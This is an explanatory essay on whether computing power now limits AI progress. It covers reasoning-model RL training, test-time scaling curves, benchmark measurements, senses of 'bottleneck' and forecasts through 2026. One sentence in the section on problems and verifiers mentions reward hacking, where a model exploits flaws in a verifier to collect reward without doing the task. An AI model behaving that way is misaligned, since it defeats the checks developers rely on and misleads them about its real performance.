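# Is Compute Now the Main Limit on AI Progress? The Argument from Reasoning Models

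## What the claim says, and how reasoning models use compute

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer it. They improve with longer training on problems with checkable answers, and improve further with more computation on each question. Some forecasters conclude that researchers already know how to build systems that are superhuman at mathematics and programming, and that the supply of computing power now determines when those systems arrive.

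If computing power is the main limit on AI progress, forecasting that progress mostly means forecasting chip production and spending, and a government that controls the chips can strongly influence the pace. If progress is limited more by a shortage of good ideas, problems to train on, or people who can keep a training run going, a new data centre will speed it up less than its owners hope.

### Compute, pre-training and scaling laws

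"Compute" means the amount of calculation that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, can perform about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second in theory and perhaps a third of that in practice, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By then, the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take ten thousand of these chips about a year.

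Most of that went into pre-training, the first stage in building a language model. The model reads trillions of tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and predicts what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The result is called the base model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a bigger model or a longer text requires more compute. Around 2020, researchers documented that the benefit of more compute follows smooth curves, which they call scaling laws. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and was one of those researchers, gives a made-up example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that cost $1 million might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and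 a $100 million model 60%.

Curves of this kind are log-linear: the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute grows by a fixed factor. Amodei's numbers fit the formula

score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars)

so that a tenfold increase adds 20 points and a doubling adds about 6. The regularity is what makes people willing to bet billions on the next point of the curve. The price is that every further step costs ten times as much as the one before it, which is how compute could come to be the thing that runs short.

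Better methods shift the whole curve. In the same example, an idea that makes training twice as efficient would cut the cost of the 40% score to $5 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds small efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes finds gains of 2 times, and once in a while finds gains of 10 times. The companies then use the savings to train smarter models, and their total spending stays the same or rises.

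### How a reasoning model learns

Users can ask an ordinary language model to write out its working step by step, producing a chain of thought. This helps, but Matthew Barnett recalls in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that with models such as the original GPT-4, the returns to longer chains diminished sharply, however cleverly the user phrased the request. In 2024 developers overcame this limit by using reinforcement learning (RL), or learning by trial and reward, to train models to produce chains of thought that lead to right answers. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known result. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its training method.

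Stripped to its essentials, the training loop has four steps.

1. The developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer. The model writes many separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A verifier judges every attempt. This may be a program that compares the answer with a stored one, a set of tests that runs the model's code, a proof checker, or another model in the role of judge.
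3. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the attempts that passed become more probable and the attempts that failed become less so.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new problems, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. The simplest version of the method makes each right attempt more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. A success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than one on an easy problem. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So RL can only help with problems the base model solves at least occasionally, and the problems have to get harder as the model gets better.

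DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for its final answers, not for sound intermediate steps. R1 still produced long, mostly sensible chains of thought, which Barnett calls remarkable given how simple the procedure is.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning shows how little compute RL can take. Epoch AI works out from the company's technical report that training took 90 rounds, with 64 problems per round and 8 attempts per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, that makes about 460 million tokens. The model has 14 billion parameters, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 14 billion × 460 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a day and a half. However, Microsoft had first trained the model on worked solutions written by an OpenAI reasoning model, so it owed much of its skill to training that OpenAI had already done. R1, which came much closer to the frontier of its day, took about 6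 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, about 15,000 times as much, and generated around 2 trillion tokens.

### Where the compute goes

Developers spend compute in four places. Pre-training long took by far the largest share. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training V3, the base model for R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $6 million at ordinary rental prices. It estimates that the RL on top of V3 used a fifth as much compute and cost about $1 million. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, another reasoning model of that period, RL used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

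Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. A user can increase it without retraining the model, for instance by asking for fifty answers and taking the most common one. But models learn many of the most effective methods during training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) gives the examples of longer chains of thought and larger teams of cooperating agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own.

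Tillman also asks whether a model can benefit from more test-time compute than it used in training. Suppose a model's chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training. Its answers may stop improving at that length, which would make a million tokens a waste, or they may keep improving. Tillman coined the term "compute extrapolation" for improvement from test-time compute beyond the most that developers used per task in training. He thinks that o1 and R1 lacked it, and that companies began to master it only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields. Without it, a developer who wants a model to reason usefully for a month must also run month-long attempts during RL.

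The fourth use, experiment compute, is the hardest to see from outside. It is the compute used to test research ideas, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth on the order of $1 billion, while commentators were marvelling at its $6 million training run. The first figure is a purchase price and the second a rental price, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain. RL may add to experiment compute, because a laboratory might have to run many trials to find out which problems and rewards work. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the companies knows how much compute such trials use.

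The four uses compete for the same chips, and to some degree one can replace another. A smaller model that computes longer can match a larger one that answers at once. Compute used for one purpose can also serve another. When a reasoning model finds a correct solution, its chain of thought becomes a training example for the next model. Barnett suspects that such examples explain the mathematics scores of even the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3. Compute that a laboratory records as test-time compute may therefore really go toward training its next model.

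### The argument in five premises

With these parts in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. More test-time compute keeps improving answers.
2. More RL compute keeps improving the model.
3. RL can take a model beyond what its base model could do.
4. Mathematics and coding supply enough problems and verifiers.
5. Methods and researchers are not scarcer than compute.

Conclusion: compute decides when superhuman performance in mathematics and coding arrives.

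The premises about test-time and RL compute started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute. The charts could not show that accuracy keeps rising beyond the range measured, and it may flatten before it reaches the level of the best mathematicians.

People who expect RL to go beyond the base model usually cite the history of games. Pre-training on human text pulls a model towards what people have written, but a reward for winning does not. Barnett compares reasoning models with the years just before AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after DeepMind had greatly scaled up its compute. The comparison is only suggestive, because a Go program can play itself forever, with a clear winner each time, while the problems used to train a language model have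 to come from somewhere.

The premise about problems and verifiers matters because RL needs plentiful feedback. RL therefore works best where checking is easy. A robot arm takes minutes to try loading a dishwasher once, while a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can judge many attempts in parallel. Barnett calls a task a "pure reasoning task" if the pre-training text contains much relevant material and a program or a reliable model can easily check solutions. He thinks most economically valuable work fails at least one of these conditions. His example is video editing, where little of the expertise is written down and judging an edit takes experience. The argument thus applies to mathematics and coding, but much more would have to be true for it to apply to the whole economy. Even in coding, a verifier can have flaws, and a model that exploits them gets the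 reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If RL only makes reliable what the base model could already do on a lucky attempt, the developer has to return to pre-training for a better base model. Pre-training also takes a great deal of compute, so the conclusion might survive, though progress would require more compute. A shortage of problems or trustworthy verifiers would weaken the argument more, because developers with extra chips would then have nothing to train on.

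If methods or researchers are scarcer than compute, the claim fails in a different way. The known recipe would still succeed eventually, but compute would no longer determine when. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew about 4 times a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Amodei guessed that efficiency gains were also worth about 4 times a year. If most of those gains came from better methods, the same 20-point step on his curve would take about 10 months, and methods would account for roughly half of it.

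### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call compute the bottleneck may mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

They may mean that known methods plus more compute would be enough to reach the goal. This is the sufficiency sense of the claim, and it can be true even if other methods would get there much faster.

People who make this claim may mean that an extra dollar spent on compute speeds progress more than an extra dollar spent on any other input. This is the marginal sense of the claim. Investors and laboratory directors need to know whether it is true in this sense, and the answer can change from year to year.

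Or they may mean, in the necessity sense, that other inputs achieve little without more compute, whether or not compute alone would be enough.

A laboratory might have a training recipe that would reach its goal if it had a hundred times as many chips. Compute is then its bottleneck in the sufficiency sense. But if only two overworked engineers know how to restart a crashed training run, so that half the chips sit idle in a typical week, hiring a third engineer would help more than buying chips. In that case, compute is not the bottleneck in the marginal sense.

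The reverse is also possible. A laboratory that lacks an essential idea can't reach its goal just by buying more chips, yet it may still need chips to test every candidate idea. Tom Davidson describes an objection of this kind in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where the "explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Sceptics object that machine learning is an empirical science, so researchers need compute to run the experiments that show what works. But Davidson thinks careful thought can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other industries suggest, and that there is a good chance compute would not slow the loop until its late stages. Economists would describe this as a disagreement about a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs.

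The premises about test-time compute, RL, base models and problems together establish that compute is sufficient, provided that the curves continue for long enough. The claim that compute sets the *date* also requires compute to be the limit in the marginal sense. Only the premise about methods and researchers addresses that, and it has the least to do with reasoning models. None of the five premises establishes that compute is necessary, though the case for restricting chip exports depends mostly on that.

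### What counts as superhuman

The word "superhuman" is also ambiguous, but Barnett gives an unusually exact definition for mathematics. He counts an AI as superhuman if, when given 30 days to prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement, it has a higher average success rate than any individual mathematician could have achieved in the same time. In 2025 he estimated a roughly 3 in 5 chance that such a system would exist by the end of 2027.

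This definition leaves out cost, and including it makes a large difference. A system is superhuman regardless of cost if it beats the best people using any amount of compute, and superhuman at a competitive cost if it does so for no more than those people would charge. OpenAI's o3 showed how far apart the two standards can be. At the end of 2024 it beat the average paid test-taker on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but at its highest setting each puzzle cost around $3,000, far more than a person would charge. Since developers can often get a higher score by using more test-time compute, systems should meet the first standard earlier and the second later, as prices fall.

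In one part of mathematics, OpenAI's model has probably now met both thresholds of Barnett's test, more than a year before his date. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model, and counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions. No mathematician fully solves some 230 open problems in 30 days. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the compute behind each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total is about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is around or below a mathematician's monthly pay.

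In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) calls frontier systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". This claim covers solving problems that people have already posed, but not choosing problems or inventing new theories.

Coding has no test as clear as Barnett's, and the proposed tests differ widely. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei described a series of milestones. Models first write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next they do 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, then 100%. Amodei said models had reached the first milestone at Anthropic, but he called it a very weak criterion. Patel remarked that if lines were the measure, compilers, the programs that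 translate code into machine instructions, could be said to write all software. The argument from reasoning models is about the later milestones, where a system does any programming task with a checkable outcome better than the best engineers.

### Who has made the claim, and in what form

In January 2025, days after R1 had caused Nvidia's share price to fall by about 17%, Amodei published an essay disagreeing with the many people who took R1 as proof that chips mattered less than they had thought. He wrote that RL on chains of thought was so new that every company was spending little on it, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. The field was therefore at a "crossover point" where several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply, which he said would end as they all raised their budgets towards hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He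 expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

He was arguing for tighter export controls on chips to China, and his company competes with Chinese ones, so he had reasons to stress what chips can do. Still, his version of the claim is fairly moderate. He gave better methods a large and regular role, and argued that compute was necessary because even DeepSeek's very talented engineers could not reach the end goal without millions of chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), published the following month and also concerned with export controls, made the related point that performance now improved with compute in deployment as well as in training.

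Other forecasters that winter stated the sufficiency claim more boldly. They reasoned that if $1 million of RL had produced R1, a company with $1 billion to spend could scale RL a thousandfold without any new ideas. They expected each model's correct solutions to train the next model, which would solve harder problems and so produce more training data. Some expected models to outperform humans at coding and scientific reasoning by 2027 or 2028. But the more careful forecasters also listed larger base models and better algorithms as causes of progress, and expected money and researchers to run short around 2030.

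A subtler version of the argument started from a weakness of test-time compute. On this view, longer search raises a score at once, but the gains soon flatten because a weak model searches in the wrong places. Chess programs, for example, could examine far more positions than a grandmaster decades before they played better. The remedy is to train the next model on the results of long searches, so that it starts with better intuition and searches further. A company that believed this would keep its most expensive models internal to produce training data and sell cheaper copies. Outsiders would then have trouble judging from the price of an answer how much compute had gone into the model's ability. Some people who accepted the new curves barely changed their forecasts for human-level AI, because they had expected some advance of this sort and thought that models costing thousands of dollars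 per task would spread slowly.

*Slowdown After 2028* objected early on that there was no public evidence that RL with checkable rewards usefully scaled beyond a very modest amount of training, or that it generalised far beyond competition mathematics and coding. On that account, the existing models had shown a first success but not yet a sustained advance. Epoch AI was more hopeful but expected the rapid scaling of RL to reach a limit. OpenAI had gone from o1 to o3 in four months with ten times the training compute. After a few more increases of that size, perhaps within a year, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs, and its compute could then grow only as fast as theirs. This would end the period that Amodei called a crossover point. The early gains took little compute and are real, but they do not show how fast models will improve once those gains are used up.

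By 2026 the tone was more confident. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that major gains in capability were coming from increased RL compute, as they had predicted the previous June. Amodei made the clearest statement of the year in the February interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute", which says that clever new techniques do not matter very much and only a handful of things do. He said RL now scaled just as pre-training had, with performance log-linear in the length of training on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks. Dwarkesh Patel had pointed out in his question that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, and Amodei based his answer partly on what Anthropic saw internally.

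Amodei's list of what matters is less centred on compute than the name suggests. The seven items are raw compute, the length of training, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of data, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two concerning the numerical stability of training. The items about data and goals amount to the premise about problems and verifiers. He plays down the need for new *kinds* of method, but someone could agree with him on that and still think that a shortage of good training problems will hold up progress.

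He was most confident about tasks whose answers can be checked, and expected AI to succeed at end-to-end coding in one or two years. He gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI at expert level across the board, within ten years. His remaining doubt about the science concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost sure AI would succeed at those too, because Anthropic already saw skills carry over from checkable tasks to others.

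By November the interviewer had taken a stronger position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, having said earlier in the year that it was most of a decade away. AI's results in mathematics changed his mind. He grants that AI systems have shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He argues that the ability matters even less in AI research, because laboratories want recipes that work and care little for theory. He thinks persistently trying one well-defined idea after another would be very valuable to them, though it has limited value to a mathematician.

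If Patel is right, laboratories could produce new methods by running more AI systems as researchers, so a shortage of researchers would become a shortage of compute. OpenAI is more guarded. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days. It also calls AI research "a complex process with many potential bottlenecks" and warns that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as measures of coding speed and experiment frequency. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

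## Whether more computation per question keeps improving answers

Within the ranges researchers have measured, more test-time compute improves answers in mathematics, programming and computer security, but barely improves them on some other kinds of questions. How much it helps depends on how a developer uses it. One model can reason for longer, many copies can try the problem separately, or a team of agents can divide the work.

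### Longer chains of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so the simplest way to give it more compute is to let it write more. With the extra text, the model can work out an intermediate result and use it later, detect a mistake, or drop one approach and try another.

An external program can control how long a model reasons. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a technique for this called budget forcing and its use on the reasoning model s1-32B. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker that ends the chain of thought, and the model moves on to its answer. To prolong it, the program suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", which encourages the model to keep exploring. The model's performance rose with the compute it used.

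In OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, rose from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as test-time compute per question grew a hundredfold. Accuracy rose less steeply with RL compute. Using more compute per question also takes longer. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that o1 took 70 hours over 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, or about ten minutes per puzzle instead of five seconds.

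By 2026 the same approach was producing new mathematics. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then gave its models varying amounts of test-time compute on the same problem and measured how often they solved it. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) compared these success rates with what many separate attempts would achieve and found that longer reasoning used the compute better.

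Rybin also estimated how much the proof cost. OpenAI had released 120 pages of summarised reasoning. He assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, or at most 2 million tokens, which would cost up to $100 at the highest raw price he knew of. This estimate covers only the successful attempt and leaves out the other Erdős problems that OpenAI gave the model.

### Many attempts, with a vote or a verifier

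Running a model many times on one problem is cruder, but its returns are easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that one attempt is right, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Repeated attempts make success likely on problems a model occasionally solves, but barely help with problems it almost never solves. If each independent attempt has a probability of success p = 0.01, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If p = 0.000001, 100 attempts give only about a 0.01% chance of success, and reaching 63% would take about a million attempts.

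The average cost of a right answer follows the same pattern. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviews a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $1, a right answer costs $100 on average when the chance of success is 1 in 100, and $1 million when it is 1 in a million.

The formula applies to a single problem, and using an average over many problems as p can give a badly wrong result. Rybin estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro solves minor open problems in 0.4% of attempts. If p were 0.004 for every such problem, a hundred attempts at each would solve a third of them. But if the model always solves one problem in 250 and never solves the rest, a hundred attempts at each will solve no more problems than one attempt at each. Rybin thinks the second case is mostly right, though he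 says this needs more experiments.

Benchmarks usually mix easy and nearly impossible problems, which helps explain why their curves often look straight when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies compute by ten. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is between 0.1 and 1 for a sixth of the problems, between 0.01 and 0.1 for another sixth, and so on down to one in a million, then each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly another sixth within reach. AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests, behaved somewhat like this. According to figures that METR quotes, its accuracy went from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. Between a thousand and a million attempts, each tenfold increase added about 5 percentage points.

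So far, a problem has counted as solved if *any* attempt is right. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, and choosing the most common one by vote doesn't always work. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer, but adding more attempts to the vote makes the 40% answer more likely to win. The right answer beats it about one time in ten with 100 votes, and fewer than one time in ten thousand with 1,000. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the right answer would win these votes almost every time. Voting therefore helps on problems where the right answer is already the most common one and does harm on others, and accuracy levels off once more votes no longer change which answers win.

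A verifier that can recognise a right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of tests, removes this limit. The system's score then equals pass@k, apart from the verifier's mistakes. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that METR quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one right attempt kept rising over a ten-thousandfold increase in attempts, often log-linearly. Where no automatic checker existed, choosing answers by voting or with models as judges improved results little beyond several hundred attempts.

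### Teams of agents

Independent attempts can't build on the parts that earlier failed attempts got right. Suppose a proof has three steps and the model finds each with probability 0.01. One attempt finds all three with probability 0.01³, or 0.000001, which is the hopeless case above. But if the system can check each step and keep the ones that work, it needs about a hundred tries per step, or three hundred in total instead of a million. A single long run can build on correct steps in this way, and so can a team of agents that share their results.

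Rybin thinks the premium "Pro" and "DeepThink" modes that OpenAI and Google sell are probably simple teams of this kind, in which some 5 to 100 copies of a model think in parallel and the system combines and refines their ideas. A developer can also add copies that criticise the drafts, and can assign each group a different approach, such as number theory or probability. Combining these methods multiplies their costs. Rybin's example starts with 60,000 tokens of reasoning for $1.80, then multiplies that cost by 10 parallel copies, 20 calls for ten rounds of writing and checking, and 10 research directions, for a total of $3,600 (his note mistakenly gives $360).

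Barnett predicted in his article for Epoch AI that developers would train models to work in such teams, and compared this to a company hiring more staff. Teams have since grown very large. Live Science reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But that success doesn't show what a team a tenth the size would have done, and the premise needs that comparison.

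### What log-linear improvement costs

On o1's curve, a hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy by 60 percentage points, or 30 points for each tenfold increase and about 9 for each doubling. If a question cost one cent at 20% accuracy, it would cost 10 cents at 50% and a dollar at 80%. Going from 70% to 80% would cost an extra 54 cents, about 46 times the 1.2 cents needed to go from 20% to 30%. The trend could not continue for long, because it would reach 100% at about $4.60 per question.

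Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, bases an objection on this. Compute has to grow exponentially for each constant gain, but readers see a straight line and think of steady progress. Ord calls this "the characteristic signature of brute force" and notes that simple repeated sampling produces curves of the same shape. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, so it gave outsiders little evidence either way. A curve that levels off at a higher score or climbs more steeply would be more convincing. Ord's example of a steeper climb is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect their choice. The compute needed to look further ahead still grows exponentially, but with half the exponent.

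The arithmetic is right, but part of the effect comes from measuring progress as a percentage of a fixed set of questions. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, instead estimated the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Task length grew sevenfold with twenty times the compute, so returns diminished, but far less sharply than an exponential compute requirement suggests.

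Improving with more compute isn't enough for superhuman performance, though, because people's results also improve with time and money. METR describes a hare-and-tortoise pattern, in which agents do better than people on small budgets and people do better on large ones. In a July 2026 note, METR still considered this accurate for most tasks but said it could change. Where this pattern holds, agents gain less than people from extra spending at large budgets, so buying more of the same compute leaves them further behind people with an equal budget.

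### Measured curves from 2025 and 2026

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful public measurements. It covers six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, run on five benchmarks with much larger token limits than usual. When a run grew too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote. Models could also keep submitting new answers. The table gives the average gain from going beyond each benchmark's usual budget. Its last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

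| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per run | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real-world software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
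| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All of these are well below o1's 30 points per tenfold increase on the AIME. The TerminalBench gain looks small only because the usual budget was already close to the new limit, and all six models were still improving at that limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and multiplying the budget by 600 made almost no difference.

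The numbers are rough, because the FrontierMath figure is based on twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models. The scoring is also generous. It counts a run as successful if any of its submissions is right, even if the model later submitted a different answer. Crediting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

On some tests, it made a large difference whether the software told the model if each submission was correct or only acknowledged receipt. On Humanity's Last Exam, going beyond the usual budget added 15.5 points with feedback on correctness and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the feedback made little difference.

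Runs also tended to end before using up their tokens. With feedback, 65% of the FrontierMath runs ended in a right answer, 30% ended because the model had begun to repeat itself, and only 5% ran out of tokens. So in most of the failures, at least under this simple set-up, the model stopped producing new ideas before it ran out of compute.

Spending the same budget on ten short runs instead of one long run raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the researchers split the budget. Hard mathematics seems to need long, connected work, which is consistent with Rybin's reading of OpenAI's curve.

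The clearest continued gains were in cybersecurity. All ten models that AISI tested on its short hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the exercises were solved only after 10 million tokens or more. A likely reason, AISI found, is that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, even in the successful run that uses the fewest tokens. With each larger budget, agents can therefore solve another group of longer tasks.

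Other studies have found limits sooner. Microsoft's *Inference Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that models built for long reasoning did better on every task it studied, but the gains shrank as the tasks grew more complex. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found that performance levelled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period. This is partly consistent with AISI's results, since on FrontierMath the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving. Individual models do reach a plateau, but in mathematics newer models have tended to reach it later.

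AISI thinks extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, mathematics and computer security. The argument from reasoning models is about those same fields, so the flat HealthBench curve does little to weaken it.

### Beyond the lengths used in training

A newer model may plateau later because its developer trained it on longer attempts, or because it can keep improving past the most compute it used per task in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

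Tillman defines the training maximum so that a few tasks with unusually high compute don't distort it. He sets it at the level of compute per task, N, such that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of all training compute. If a training run spent 10¹⁷ FLOP on every task except one, which got 10²¹, the model would learn almost nothing from that one task, but counting it would make the maximum ten thousand times too high.

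He then measures extrapolation with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If N is 100,000 tokens and the model's answers stop improving at 2 million, the ceiling is 20.

The *slope* compares the gains past N with those that the earlier trend would have brought. Let f be the curve that fits performance up to N, extended to higher amounts of compute. At some larger amount C, the slope is the number s for which

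performance at C = f(N) + s × [f(C) − f(N)]

Suppose the model scores 50% at 100,000 tokens and has been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase. The trend predicts 60% at a million tokens. If the model scores 55% instead, the slope is 0.5. The slope is 1 if the old trend continues and 0 if extra compute doesn't help. With a steady slope of 0.5 and a ceiling of 20, extra reasoning could add at most 0.5 × 10 × log₁₀ 20, or 6.5 points. Tillman expects the slope to fall as compute moves further past N, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

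There is good evidence that early reasoning models gained little from reasoning for longer than they were trained to. *e3* (2025) tested several of them with up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training limits. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought virtually no improvement, so the models stopped improving at close to their training limits. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that one family of methods for extending this range reached about three to four times the training budget before performance levelled off. Its own method has the model reason in successive rounds instead of in one ever longer text.

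The evidence for newer models is more indirect. AISI found that the latest ones scored still higher with more than 100 million tokens per task. It also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not make, on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. These token counts are thousands of times larger than those at which the models of 2025 stopped improving. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects the counts to keep growing. Palazzolo's *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* quotes him saying at a July 2026 conference that models may soon "work for weeks or indefinitely".

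However, outsiders can't tell from a curve that still rises at 100 million tokens whether a model is extrapolating or was trained on very long tasks. Tillman notes that people outside the laboratories don't know how training compute was divided among tasks. His claim that companies have begun to master extrapolation is plausible, particularly for mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is getting closer to a solution, but it can't be confirmed unless a company publishes its N.

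### Costs that recur with every question

A company pays for a training run once and spreads that cost over all later use, but it pays for test-time compute every time someone asks a question. A model that needs too much compute per task therefore becomes too expensive to be useful. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives this difference as the reason for asking how much recent progress has come from test-time compute.

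MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to give answers of the same quality. Which option is cheaper depends on the number of questions. Suppose, with invented prices, that a company can either raise its training budget from $100 million to $1 billion or get the same quality by spending 25 cents per question instead of 1 cent. The larger training run costs $900 million more but saves 24 cents per question, so it pays for itself after 3.75 billion questions. A popular chatbot might well answer that many. For someone who wants answers to 4,000 open problems in mathematics, longer reasoning is cheaper. The recurring cost therefore matters much more for a superhuman assistant in everyday use than for the first superhuman mathematical results. But MIRI also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given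 test-time budget, so the best results still require both more training and longer reasoning.

Redwood Research adds that a rising bill isn't always a bad sign. If an agent spends $10 on a job that would cost $100 to have a person do, and its successor spends $1,000 on a job that would cost $10,000, the bill has grown a hundredfold but is still a tenth of the human cost. AISI's data on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens suggest a similar pattern. The tokens needed grow with human working time raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Doing long tasks reliably takes more tokens than that, as the twentyfold increase for a sevenfold gain showed.

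Falling prices also help offset exponential costs. In an early 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord estimated that costs fall by a factor of about 4 each year, with a factor of about 3 coming from better algorithms and 1.4 from cheaper hardware. On a curve like o1's, a customer who spent the same amount each year would gain 18 points a year from that alone. Ord used the same rate to estimate that o3's $3,000 puzzle attempts would take about five years to fall to $3, the price an untrained person would charge. However, prices have fallen much faster for some tasks than for others, so a single rate is a poor guide to any one task.

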